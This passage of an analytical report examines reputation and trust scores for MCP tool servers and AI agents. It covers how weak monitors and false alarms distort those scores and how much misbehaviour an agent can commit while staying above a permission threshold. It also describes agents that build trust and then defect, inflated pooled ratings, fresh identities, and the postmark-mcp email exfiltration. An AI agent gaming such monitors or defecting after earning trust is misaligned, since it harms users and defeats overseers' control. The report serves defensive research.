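If the host requires a score of 0.9 before it sends invitations without asking, the detected failure ends that permission. The server would need 48 more successes to get back to 16/17. With a penalty of 1, the score would have fallen only to 16/18, or 0.89, and the server would have needed 16 successes to return to 16/17.

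If the host misses the failure, the score rises from 0.941 to 0.944. An unnoticed false result therefore raises the score as much as a correct one. The postmark-mcp package would have benefited in this way, because it kept sending the emails users asked for while copying them to its developer.

### Why a score is only as good as detection

With fading, the score settles around a value that depends on how often the provider succeeds. Nipu and colleagues show that if each check succeeds with probability *ρ*, this value is

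*T\* = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))*

With a penalty of 3, a provider that is right 90% of the time settles at a score of 0.75, and one that is right 30% of the time settles at about 0.13. The score is deliberately lower than the success rate, so a host should not read 0.75 as a 75% chance that the next result is correct.

A weak monitor inflates the score the formula gives. If a provider errs in 10% of calls but the monitor detects only 10% of those errors, the host records failures in 1% of calls, and the score settles at 0.97. A provider that errs in only 1% of calls gets the same score if the monitor detects every error. More calls would not distinguish the two providers, because the host records missed errors as successes.

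False alarms and the choice of what counts as a failure distort the score in the other direction. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested their own prompt-injection filter, which can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. One version flagged 11.70% of harmless texts if referrals counted as alarms, but 1.51% if only blocks did. If a host recorded failures for an honest provider at these rates, the provider's score would settle at 0.72 or 0.96 respectively. It would lose permission to send invitations only at the lower score.

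Raising the penalty does not solve this. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) calculates how often an agent can misbehave, and have the misbehaviour recorded, while keeping its reputation above a threshold in the long run. With starting values *α* and *β*, a threshold equal to the starting score and a fixed penalty *k*, the rate of misbehaviour must stay below

*β / (αk + β)*

For *α* = *β* = 1, the threshold is 0.5. An agent can then misbehave in just under half its actions if good and bad evidence count equally, or in just under a quarter if bad evidence carries a penalty of 3. With a threshold of 0.9 and the same penalty, the limit is one action in 28. Even with perfect detection, a calendar server that handles 28 calls a day could then misbehave nearly once a day and keep its permissions.

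The paper also considers penalties that grow with every failure, so that a server misbehaving at any constant rate is eventually excluded. But false alarms increase the penalty too. SHIELD, the monitor that compares a server's results with its earlier ones, wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest results, so a host that fed those flags into a growing penalty would eventually exclude every honest server.

### Earning trust and then defecting

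A server can behave well until its score is high and then turn hostile. Unless old evidence loses weight over time, a long good record limits how much a new failure lowers the score. After 150 successes instead of 15, one detected failure in the worked example would reduce the score only to 151/155, or 0.97, and the server would keep its permission to send invitations. That may be reasonable if the server got a free hour slightly wrong, but not if it was confirmed to have stolen data. This is a good argument for a fixed rule that blocks a server after a confirmed theft, whatever its score.

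Nipu and colleagues simulated an agent that became untrustworthy after 80 steps. They tracked five kinds of trust, including whether the agent's statements were reliable and whether it behaved cooperatively. After the change, its statements passed only 30% of checks, down from about 90%, but it remained as cooperative as before. A gate based only on cooperative behaviour would never have removed the agent's risky permission. Using a combined score, which gives most weight to the weakest kind of trust, removed it 3.1 steps after the change on average. The simulation assumes that every kind of trust has an informative check. It also uses randomly generated numbers, so it tests the formula rather than a real monitor.

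The system in *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) responded more slowly in a test with working language models. It protected teams of coding agents, some of which behaved normally until a trigger appeared. The system audits messages between agents, sharply lowers an agent's score after an unsafe message, and isolates the agent if its score falls below 0.3. In a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the score dropped at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time, and the system isolated the agent only at turn 69. The audit could still block individual messages before then, so some earlier attacks may have failed.

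This patience had a purpose, as a comparison with immediate isolation shows.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after any failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Giving up 2.4 percentage points of protection let the team complete almost as many tasks as it did with no defence. That seems a good trade for coding mistakes that somebody can correct later. It would be worse for a tool that makes payments, where a host may not want to wait for a pattern of bad behaviour.

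A high score can also make defection more attractive. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent whose reputation brings it business. Leaving out deposits, its earnings in one period are

*if it cheats: θv − κ*

*if it stays honest: fv − c*

Here *v* is the value that customers entrust to the agent, *θ* the share it can steal, *κ* the cost of starting again, *f* its fee and *c* the cost of good service. Suppose the agent can steal 60%, earns a 5% fee, would pay $100 to start again and has no service costs. When customers entrust it with $100, cheating loses $40 and honesty earns $5. Once its reputation leads them to entrust it with $1,000, cheating earns $500 and honesty earns $50.

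The comparison covers only one period. An honest agent also keeps its future income, which may be worth more than $500, and Gatta and colleagues study when that is enough to deter cheating. They also consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. A larger deposit makes cheating less profitable but also ties up more of an honest agent's money. For a tool provider, the entrusted value might be access to a mailbox. A host that automatically widens access as the provider's score rises also increases what the provider could take.

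### New identities and providers with no record

Reputation deters a provider only if losing it has consequences, and it has few if the provider can easily abandon a bad name and open a new account. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the identity that a system records from the person or company that can be held responsible. A public record attached to that identity does not necessarily lead to the responsible party. Checking who publishes a server makes a fresh start harder, so it also makes later reputation more useful.

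A host can reduce the value of a new identity by giving newcomers few permissions, but this also restricts honest newcomers. Choosing a starting score partly means weighing these effects. The worked example starts at 0.5, while DynaTrust starts every agent at 1.0. When DynaTrust isolates an agent, it creates a replacement with the same role and a clean record, and this replacement reached about 0.95 within three turns. A clean record is sensible for a replacement the operator creates, but it would be a mistake to give one to a provider who returns under a new name.

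A single score also hides how much evidence supports it. A server with no record and a server with ten successes and ten equally weighted failures both score 0.5, but the host knows more about the second. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which covers agents maintaining a shared knowledge base, assigns roles by both the score and the number of interactions. It also reduces the weight of good and bad evidence equally while an agent is inactive. This preserves the score but shrinks the evidence behind it, so an old reputation does not give an agent permanent authority.

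Many tool servers may not last long enough to build a track record. *Exposed by Design* (2026) scanned the internet for MCP servers in July 2026. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan, 193 were missing three days later, though some may have moved or been offline only briefly. Even so, a host that waits for a hundred calls before relaxing its rules would never relax them for a large share of such servers.

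### Sharing ratings between users

Hosts could fill these gaps by pooling their evidence. If a thousand users each call a new server once in a day, together they have a useful record by the end of it. MCPShield lets users opt in to sharing descriptions of malicious servers, so that one user's discovery can protect the others and spare them from repeating the checks.

Pooling also lets a dishonest provider raise its own score by reporting false successes, if it controls enough accounts. Starting from *a* = *b* = 1, 98 invented successes produce a score of 99/100. Competitors can invent failures in the same way. DynaTrust gives more weight to agents with good records when they vote on a suspicious message, but acknowledges that a coordinated group could still dominate the vote.

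Two published methods can limit this. *Deliberative Curation* combines each agent's own record with a network-wide score that starts from a set of agents the administrators already trust. In the negotiation system in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, each agent keeps private evidence about the others instead of pooling it. Private evidence is harder to fake but takes longer to collect.

Even honest ratings may not apply to every user, because a server can return correct results to most users and false ones to a few. Negative reports from other users are therefore stronger evidence than positive ones. A confirmed theft from one user is a reason for everyone to stop using the server, but a thousand satisfied users do not show that it treats the next one the same way.

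### New versions and new owners

A trust score describes past behaviour, and a new version may behave differently. Servers in Kraishan's census often changed even what they advertised from one version to the next. If the host keeps the whole record, a harmful release inherits the trust that earlier releases earned, but deleting the record at each release lets a provider erase its failures by publishing an update.

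A host can weigh a provider's past successes and failures differently. When the provider releases new code, there is a case for discounting earlier successes because they are weak evidence about that code, but a past theft is still evidence about the people responsible. If the provider is sold, the new owner has not earned the trust built under the old one and may not deserve blame for earlier failures. However, a host that forgives failures after every sale encourages sham sales.

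Resetting the score would have helped only a little with postmark-mcp. If a host had counted each of the fifteen harmless versions as one success, the harmful version would have started with a score of 0.94, or 0.5 after a reset. But the host would then have counted every email that version sent as a success, so the score would have returned to 0.94 after fifteen emails.

### Whether scores predict later compromise

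No study appears to have shown that a trust score predicts which tool servers will later become malicious or be compromised. The tests of MCPShield used servers the researchers knew were malicious and measured whether MCPShield stopped them. The Beta scores come from simulations and agent teams in which the researchers decided which participants would misbehave and when.

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) assigns real tool servers trust scores from 0 to 100, using a scanner that compares their tool definitions with known injection patterns. It counts servers that score 70 or above as safe and treats that label as correct in the rest of its analysis, without checking it against the servers' later behavior.

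To test whether trust scores predict incidents, researchers would have to record the scores of many servers and later compare the number of confirmed incidents among high-scoring and low-scoring ones. Confirmed incidents such as postmark-mcp are rare, so the study would need to cover many servers over a long period. Researchers would also need to find incidents without relying on the monitor used to produce the scores, because otherwise an attack that the monitor missed would count as evidence that the score was right.
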